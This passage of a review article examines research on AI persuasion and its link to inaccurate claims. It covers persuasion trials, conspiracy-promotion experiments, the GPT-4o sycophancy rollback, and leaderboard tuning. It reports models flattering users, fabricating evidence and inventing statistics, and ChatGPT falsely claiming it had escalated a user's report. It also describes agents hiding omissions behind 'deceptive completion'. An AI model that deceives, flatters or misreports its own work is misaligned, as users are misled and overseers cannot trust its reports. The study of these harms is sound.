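A language model with web search rated the accuracy of each of the 466,769 claims the models made to participants on a scale from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Among models given the same general chat tuning, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. However, changing the tuning or the instructions often moved persuasiveness and accuracy in opposite directions.

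| What changed | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model chose the replies (Llama 3.1 8B and 405B) | +2.32 pp | −2.22 pp |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues (same models) | +0.26 pp, not significant | +4.89 pp |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 pp | −12.53 pp |
| An instruction to fabricate (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73 pp, not significant | −2.51 pp |

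### Choosing persuasive replies or imitating them

The top two rows of the table show the persuasion training methods from the first section: using a reward model to pick among candidate replies, and fine-tuning on dialogues that had shifted opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested each method alone, both together, and neither.

The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, and added about one claim per conversation. With it, Llama 3.1 8B shifted opinions by about 9 percentage points instead of 6, as much as the far larger GPT-4o from August 2024. Models that companies had already tuned heavily became only 0.63 percentage points more persuasive on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selecting among them to make much difference.

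Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive dialogues made them more accurate but not detectably more persuasive. Some of the dialogues probably came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made fewer inaccurate claims than Llama 3.1 8B, so the Llama models may have learned its accuracy along with its style. Training on persuasive material need not lower accuracy if the examples are accurate enough.

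A smaller study found nearly the opposite pattern for persuasion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues compared three stages of training on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that seldom refuses requests. They fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally used a variant of direct preference optimisation on pairs of arguments that differed in persuasiveness.

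The study measured persuasiveness by asking 835 American participants to rate their agreement with a statement before and after reading a text on each of ten issues. A language model helped only to choose the training settings, by marking sample outputs as coherent or gibberish. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the shift in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone. The preference stage added 0.03, which was not significant.

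The models' starting points may explain the difference. Hackenburg's Llama models could already hold a conversation and argue a case, whereas Dalmiere's had just learned to continue text from conspiracy websites, so they had more to gain from practice at writing arguments. The preference stage also reused the arguments from the fine-tuning stage, which left little new to learn.

In the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, texts from GPT-4 moved readers no more than a neutral text did, while the written messages from GPT-4o in Hackenburg's trial shifted opinions by about 7 percentage points. The GPT-4 result makes the whole comparison harder to trust. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their study. They did not measure accuracy, so their results cannot show whether the more persuasive texts were also less true.

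### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies in their trial, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. An instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.60 percentage points (pp), compared with 8.34 pp for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 pp, despite widespread concern about it.

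Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to shift opinions more, by about 0.30 percentage points for each additional claim. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested.

The information prompt lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models, even though it asked for high-quality facts. With this prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

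GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. If we take 25 and 10 as round figures, accurate claims rose from about 8 to 15 or 16 per conversation and inaccurate ones from about 2 to 9 or 10, so only about half of the additional claims were accurate.

The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These shifted opinions by 15.9 percentage points and contained about 22 claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

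The two versions of GPT-4o had the same estimated size but different post-training. Their persuasive effects differed by 3.50 percentage points, more than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not made its tuning methods public, so the comparison cannot show which change made the newer version more persuasive, or whether the same change made it less accurate.

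### Why falsehood looks like a by-product

A model pushed to make more claims might persuade by their number, and make more errors because it runs short of reliable material. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests this shortage as one possible explanation. Another possibility is that false claims persuade better than true ones, since an invented statistic can fit an argument perfectly, but AISI, which carried out the study with several universities, stresses that the findings do not imply this.

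Two results support this view. The first is that Llama 3.1 405B did not become more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to use fabricated information. But this was a weak test, because the instruction made only about one more claim in every 40 inaccurate, so even very effective lies would hardly have changed average persuasiveness.

The other result comes from comparing all the conditions in the trial. Suppose each accurate claim shifts opinion by *a* and each inaccurate one by *f*. Then

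shift = *a* × accurate claims + *f* × inaccurate claims
= *a* × all claims + (*f* − *a*) × inaccurate claims

If the total number of claims is fixed, the effect of inaccurate claims is *f* − *a*, the extra persuasion from replacing a true claim with a false one. This difference was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand of MIT, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

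But *f* may still equal *a*, because a false claim that the listener believes could persuade just as well as a true one. In that case, falsehood is a by-product in the sense that the model would be just as persuasive if it replaced its false claims with true ones. If it had no more true claims to use, dropping the false ones would make it less persuasive.

The trial cannot settle this because it did not randomize accuracy while holding the number of claims fixed. The information prompt may also have changed the kind of claim, since an exact statistic is easier to get wrong than a general statement. Human fact-checkers agreed closely with the automatic accuracy scores (a correlation of 0.84), but they checked only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The scores may be less reliable for models that make more errors.

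The researchers also did not compare the models' claims with their answers to neutral questions, so the results concern accuracy, not honesty. They never trained a model on a reward that penalised falsehood. The courtroom experiment in the previous section did, and its models became more persuasive while using fewer forbidden tactics, but their audience was another model.

### Expert persuaders and a slower AI

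If information density makes models persuasive, a model should lose its advantage when it can make only as many claims as a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a series of experiments with 6,923 British participants. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, received the information prompt in the political conversations.

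The models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 percentage points, professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Many of them then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more claims (only 1.6 more per conversation) but were not significantly more persuasive.

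The researchers then slowed the AI down to match the debaters, so it sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 words almost at once. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the fast or slow version. But the slow version also gave people shorter messages and more time to think of objections, so the number of claims may not be the only cause.

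These trials did measure accuracy, again with an automatic fact-checker. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, as expected if *f* equals *a*.

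Participants hardly noticed when a persuader was less accurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In the battery example, this corresponds to a very low *q*, the chance that a person catches an error. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that if listeners cannot filter out errors, the people who develop and deploy persuasive AI are mainly responsible for keeping it accurate.

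When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Voters in three countries

Models have a harder task persuading people about an election than about a general political issue, because many voters already have a preferred candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do.

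Facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' character, according to Nature Asia (2025). The facts and evidence were not always accurate, and in all three countries the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". They warn that such models can spread errors unevenly even when told to remain truthful. This fits the idea that models run short of reliable facts, since a model should make more errors when arguing for the side it has fewer reliable facts to support. The shortage could be in its training text or in the evidence that exists for that side.

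Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People who don't expect this from a chatbot may be less cautious.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

On most political issues, both sides can find true facts to support their case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied conspiracy theories, where one side has far fewer such facts. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

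In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when promoting it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when debunking it. The ordinary GPT-4o produced similar shifts of 11.9 and 12.9 points. The difference between promoting and debunking was not statistically significant for either model, so these averages give no evidence that the truth was easier to argue for.

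Debunking did produce more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants nevertheless rated the model's arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative.

The researchers told participants afterwards that the promoting model had misled them, and a further conversation corrected its false claims. Participants' belief then fell below its starting level. The correction came immediately, so the trial did not test how well correction would work after someone had held the belief for months.

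#### An instruction to be accurate

The prompts in these two experiments allowed the model to lie. In a third, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model promoted a theory, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its arguments for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0 points.

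Part of this drop occurred because the model argued for the theory in only 85% of the conversations where it was supposed to, down from 97%, and sometimes ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before.

This result complicates the by-product account. The number of substantive claims per conversation hardly changed, at 12.0 compared with 12.6 (averaged over promotion and debunking), so a shortage of claims cannot easily explain the loss of persuasion. True facts that favour a false theory are probably weaker evidence than claims a model can invent. In this setting *f* may well exceed *a*, even if the two are equal in ordinary political argument. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited participants for the two experiments separately, and the instruction may also have made the model's tone more cautious.

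Accuracy did not remove the effect entirely either. In the first two experiments, promotion raised belief by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores. With the accuracy instruction, the corresponding increase was 5.1 points. A model can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, as chatbot C did with the home battery, and a fact-checker who examines each sentence separately would find little to correct.

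#### Differences between models

The last experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards, and the prompt explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results for each model when the researchers told it to promote a theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Average change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
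| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

Among the three models that usually complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that lying more does not reliably increase persuasion. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so capable models do not necessarily produce propaganda on request.

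Participants in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they come to believe.

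### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions allow a more direct comparison, because each has a correct answer and researchers can pay people to find it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,242 participants. (Earlier versions of the paper list Philipp Schoenegger as first author.) Some participants took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. On each question, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion.

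| Persuader's aim | Followed Claude | Followed a paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Incorrect answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Quiz takers chose the correct answer 88.6% of the time after Claude's truthful advice and a wrong answer 45.7% of the time after its deceptive advice. This gap overstates the advantage of truthful advice, because many quiz takers would have chosen the correct answer anyway. If people working alone would get 71.5% right, truthful advice would have raised the share of correct answers by about 17 points, and deceptive advice would have raised the share of wrong answers by about the same amount. If people working alone did better than 71.5%, deceptive advice would have changed more answers than truthful advice.

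Claude's lead over human persuaders was also larger for deception (10.3 percentage points) than for truth (3.5). This does not mean that Claude was especially good at deception, because people already followed truthful human advice 85% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Claude achieved about 23% of the possible improvement over humans for truthful advice and 16% for deceptive advice.

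Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude succeeded because it wrote with more conviction than the human persuaders. That explanation does not fit the expert trials, where the AI used fewer emphatic words than its human rivals and still won. In the quiz, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, while the human persuaders did not.

### When truth has an advantage

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that largely avoids the quiz's baseline problem. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who had earlier run the three-party Turing tests, worked on it with three colleagues. The experiment used 30 questions on science, logic and probability that students answered correctly only about half the time. The students first answered all the questions and rated their confidence. GPT-4.5 then discussed five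 of the questions with each student and argued for an assigned answer.

On the questions students had been least sure about, the model persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% of the time when it argued for the right one. The difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, arguing for the right answer also gave the model no advantage on such questions.

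The result was different in each student's first conversation, which was about a question they had answered with high confidence. In the two experiments combined, when the model argued against a student's answer, it succeeded 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. This is probably because students who were confidently right knew more about the question than those who were confidently wrong, which helped them see through a false argument. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs confirmation.

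Feedback mattered as much as prior knowledge. In one experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and students were told the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, 61% still followed its advice, compared with 89% of students who received no feedback.

In a later experiment, the last question was one that each student had answered correctly and very confidently. A consistently wrong assistant talked 48% of them out of the right answer when they had received no feedback, compared with 21% when they had.

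So neither truth nor lying has a general persuasive advantage in a conversation with a language model. Truth does better when listeners know enough to test an argument or soon learn who was right, and when the model must defend a false conclusion without inventing evidence. A developer who requires accuracy may lose little persuasiveness on issues with plenty of good evidence, and more when the position is false. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not know, and in many areas nobody tells them the right answer soon afterwards.

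## Observations of deployed systems

Companies rarely publish how they tune the models they sell, so most observations of deployed systems show how a model behaves but not which training step caused that behavior. The main exception is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days and whose changes it later described.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

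OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

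A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless can together make training favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.4 lower than a frank one, while user feedback scores it 0.6 higher. If feedback has 20% of the total weight, the flattering reply scores 0.2 lower overall. At 50%, it scores 0.1 higher. The two replies tie at 40%, and several small changes can together push the weight past that point even if none would do so alone.

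OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The user trial should have carried little weight because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures were close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to improve, so a model that had learned to please people would pass. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it measured hallucination and deception mostly to track progress rather than to decide whether to release a model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. It later said this was the wrong decision.

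OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to announce even subtle updates. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may reduce flattery that users soon tire of, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and users can stay satisfied with a false belief for years.

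The behaviour appeared with the update and stopped when OpenAI restored the old version, which is strong evidence that this round of tuning caused it. The evidence that the thumbs ratings were responsible is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison in which it removed only that signal. Neither account reports whether factual accuracy fell. The version of GPT-4o that made more false claims in the largest persuasion trial dates from March, so this update cannot explain that result.

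Such behaviour continued after the old version was restored. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words that a user named Allan Brooks exchanged with ChatGPT, mostly in May 2025. For nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged his belief that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes these as false promises. One case cannot show how common this behaviour was or which stage of training produced it.

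### How a public ranking can reward style

Developers also compete publicly for visitors' approval on Arena (formerly LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena), the website whose votes Wen and colleagues used as a training reward. A visitor submits a prompt, two randomly chosen anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks a favourite (Willison, 2025). The site converts the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use. Willison notes on his weblog that the ranking influences billions of dollars of investment.

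The site does not require voters to check the answers they compare. Surge AI describes a vote in which the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly stated that the rectangular pan has almost twice the area. Surge AI sells human evaluations, so it has an interest in making the site look bad, and a single vote does not show how often this happens.

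In 2024 the site introduced a correction for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it as an extra term in the scoring formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (score A − score B) + γ × (style difference between the two answers)

γ measures how much voters reward a style feature, and the site estimates it from the votes together with the models' scores. For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A 20-token gap is therefore small between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (0.02) but large between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33). The correction also covers headings, bold text and lists. After the researchers applied it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

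Length mattered far more than formatting. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the analysis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using a language model to label each chatbot's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, before adjusting for length or for which model wrote the answer. In the full analysis, the coefficient for a very positive tone was about an eighth of the one for length. Emojis had almost no effect. Cheerful models may therefore owe their popularity more to the length of their answers than to their tone.

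Li and colleagues point out that an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, in which case the correction for length and format removes credit that the model deserved. The correction also does not account for accuracy, so a model still receives full credit when its confident false answer beats a correct one of the same length and format.

### The special Llama 4 model

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on the LMArena leaderboard, where it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled the version experimental, but Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed it was the model Meta had released. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

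LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head matchups involving a Llama 4 model. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The model dropped in the ranking when Chen and colleagues corrected for style and tone. The public version, which lacked this expressive style, ranked below rivals that were months old, Neowin reported.

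The two versions came from the same model family but were tuned differently, so comparing them gives better evidence about tuning than comparing models from different companies. The comparison shows that a developer can rise many places in the ranking by tuning a model to appeal to voters. It cannot show that the popular version was less truthful, because the voters did not measure accuracy.

### What Arena does now

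The rules LMArena published in May 2025 limit the public ranking to generally available models, so an entry like Meta's would no longer be listed. Companies may still test several unreleased versions anonymously before choosing which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises this private testing and companies' unequal access to the site's data for letting some companies fit their models to the Arena.

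LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that private testing gives a minimal advantage because new votes keep arriving after release and soon correct a lucky score. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, the top score will indeed be partly chance, and new votes will bring it down. But if one version wins because voters prefer its manner, new votes will confirm its advantage, whether or not its answers are more accurate.

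Since September 2025, LMArena has marked the scores of models it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also discards votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. The site still applies the style correction to text, but in August 2025 it stopped applying it by default to its ranking of search tools, where style affects votes differently. A 2026 complaint by the user andreferretti, *Text style control is out of sync*, prompted an Arena employee to update the corrected text ranking by hand.

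Arena also ranks agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and it publishes a separate Alignment Index for them, a newer measure that comes closer to measuring honesty. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, the site revised this index on 17 November 2026. Several language models from different companies now review each sampled session in full, and the site records a failure when a majority of them agree. One kind of failure is "deceptive completion". For example, a user asks for slides that include everything in their notes, and the agent delivers slides that cover seven of the eight points without mentioning the omission.

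The site had previously relied on users to object. Most models' failure rates rose under the new method, which suggests that users had been missing some failures, although Arena widened its definitions at the same time. In terms of the battery example, the reviewers make it more likely that someone catches an error. The index does not affect the main agent ranking, so a model can still rank highly there despite a poor record of deceptive completions.

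### Advice that takes the user's side

Popularity rankings show which answers people choose, but not how those answers affect them. In March 2026, Myra Cheng, who also led the work on human-like tone, and her colleagues published a study in *Science* that examined both. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they first gave 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, questions about personal dilemmas. Some came from existing collections of requests for advice. Another 2,000 were based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum had concluded that the poster had.

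Across these two sets, the models sided with the user 49% more often than people did. This is a relative figure, so if people had sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would have done so in about 60. The Reddit posts probably widen the gap, because the researchers selected cases that people had already condemned. In a third set, which described thousands of harmful acts, some of them illegal, the models endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time.

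The models seldom told users explicitly that they were right. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years that he or she was unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. A model replied that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A reader could take this reply for a balanced assessment.

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, as Wu and colleagues note in their review. Participants discussed either a prepared dilemma or a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to accept responsibility, apologise or make amends. Yet they trusted its replies more and were more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Participants rated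 the two kinds of model equally objective, which suggests that they did not notice the flattery.

The experiments randomly assigned people to a model, so they give good evidence that sycophantic replies change judgement. They do not show how the 11 commercial models became sycophantic, because the researchers tested only finished products. They do suggest how training on user feedback could contribute. If people trust flattering replies more and want more of them, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will tend to reward flattery, which is consistent with the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in training data.

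### Deception tests and guessing in late 2026

Two developments from the autumn of 2026 concern honesty and accuracy in the newest models. Neither shows that tuning for persuasion was the cause.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

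The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let evidence of deception block a launch, but it is little evidence of what caused the deception. A model that carries out long tasks may learn to report success falsely because its training rewards finished work, even when no human judgment is involved. Preference training could also contribute.

Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and looks at those they fail to answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

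Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a rate of 59% and the second a rate of 4%, the first gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40 questions and the second gives one or two. The rate does not measure how much a model knows, and a cautious model may decline questions it would have got right. The comparison is also inexact because the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at a lower setting.

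Differences this large among models of similar ability suggest that developers can influence guessing through training, but the differences do not show how. Raters who prefer confident answers would encourage guessing, and so would an automatic test that gives credit for correct answers and none for admitting ignorance.

### Persuasion outside experiments

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for the influence of AI persuasion after the US midterm elections in November and found almost none, though it should be visible outside the laboratory if models can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. Polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective AI advertising should have produced a late swing towards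 the Republicans.

Tadepalli also points to covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's first report on campaigns that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The election results are weak evidence by themselves. A party can lose for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Most of the advertisements were also not conversations, the format in which models have persuaded people best. Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in contact for an hour or more.

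Given those figures, the chatbot could be as persuasive as the experiments found without visibly affecting the result. Suppose every voter who replied moved by 10 percentage points, roughly the effect of the best strategy in the largest trial. The average shift across everyone the campaign texted would then be 0.17 points, far too small to detect with a polling error of four points. Tadepalli gives a similar explanation. Study participants have agreed to pay attention and may not hold their views strongly, while a canvasser or an unknown account online first has to get people to listen.

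Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes the same case about attention and adds an estimate of costs. He cites calculations by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is at most about half because the campaign still has to pay to reach voters, even though generating the text costs almost nothing.

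Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that present systems fall somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. One exception Linch discusses is a covert test that researchers in Zurich ran on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Accounts run by a language model performed at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. OpenAI had placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile in an earlier test, in which contractors only rated written arguments. Some of the Reddit accounts lied about who they were, posing for example as a trauma counsellor or a victim of rape.

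The Reddit test shows that a model can change minds when people do not know they are dealing with one. It does not show whether people would pay attention to arguments they had not asked for, since users of that forum ask for counterarguments. The researchers also deceived people without their consent, and abandoned the study after strong criticism.

There is also some evidence on behaviour. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Linch objects that the sums were fractions of a pound, so people may be much harder to persuade when they have more to lose.

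A stronger reply is that election results would not show how sycophancy affects users. Tadepalli deliberately limits the question to political and social media messages, which reach people who did not ask for them. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel or a business idea have already given it their attention, as Brooks and the participants in Cheng's study did. A sycophantic model would push each of them further towards what they already believed. Across millions of users, those shifts would go in different directions, so they would not produce a swing towards any party or show up in a poll.

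Companies could measure this kind of influence on users' beliefs. OpenAI already gives different versions of a model to different groups of users before a launch and compares their ratings. Some weeks later, it could also ask those users what they believe about the questions they brought to the model, and check their answers where the truth is known.

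## Tests of training methods that reward accuracy or honesty directly

In earlier experiments, researchers reduced inaccuracy or dishonesty by penalizing forbidden tactics, adapting the tone to the subject, or instructing the model to argue truthfully. Other researchers have made truth part of the training reward. Such a method removes the trade-off if the model becomes more accurate and people like its answers as much as before. If they like the answers less, the developer has traded some appeal for accuracy.

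### Factuality as a preference

The earliest of these methods keep preference training but change what counts as the better answer. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had small Llama models write several biographies of the same person, or several answers to the same medical question. They split each text into single claims and scored it for truthfulness. They then paired texts written for the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring text in each pair as the preferred answer. Ten biographies of one person gave up to 45 pairs. They trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

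One scoring method used the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The other needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one.

After training with the Wikipedia score, Llama 2 7B's biographies averaged 17.1 correct claims and 2.0 incorrect ones, compared with 12.2 and 5.2 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Training with the confidence score reduced incorrect claims almost as much, to 2.1, but also slightly reduced correct ones, to 11.3. Human fact-checkers confirmed a large gain for Llama 1, whose accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85% with the Wikipedia score.

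The confidence score is closer to a reward for honesty than for accuracy. It measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, so a misconception that the model repeats 20 times out of 20 gets the maximum score.

GPT-4 rated the more accurate, Wikipedia-trained versions as less conversational than their fine-tuned counterparts on 78% of questions for Llama 1 and 66% for Llama 2. Tian and colleagues checked that the claims were relevant but did not measure whether readers liked the texts less.

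In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured both accuracy and helpfulness. They tuned Llama 2 70B on pairs chosen for helpfulness, on pairs chosen for factuality, and on both. GPT-4 then compared the models' replies to 805 general instructions with those of the model trained for helpfulness alone.

| Preference training | Win rate | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography |
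|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Helpfulness | 50% (reference) | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factuality | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Full FLAME method | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

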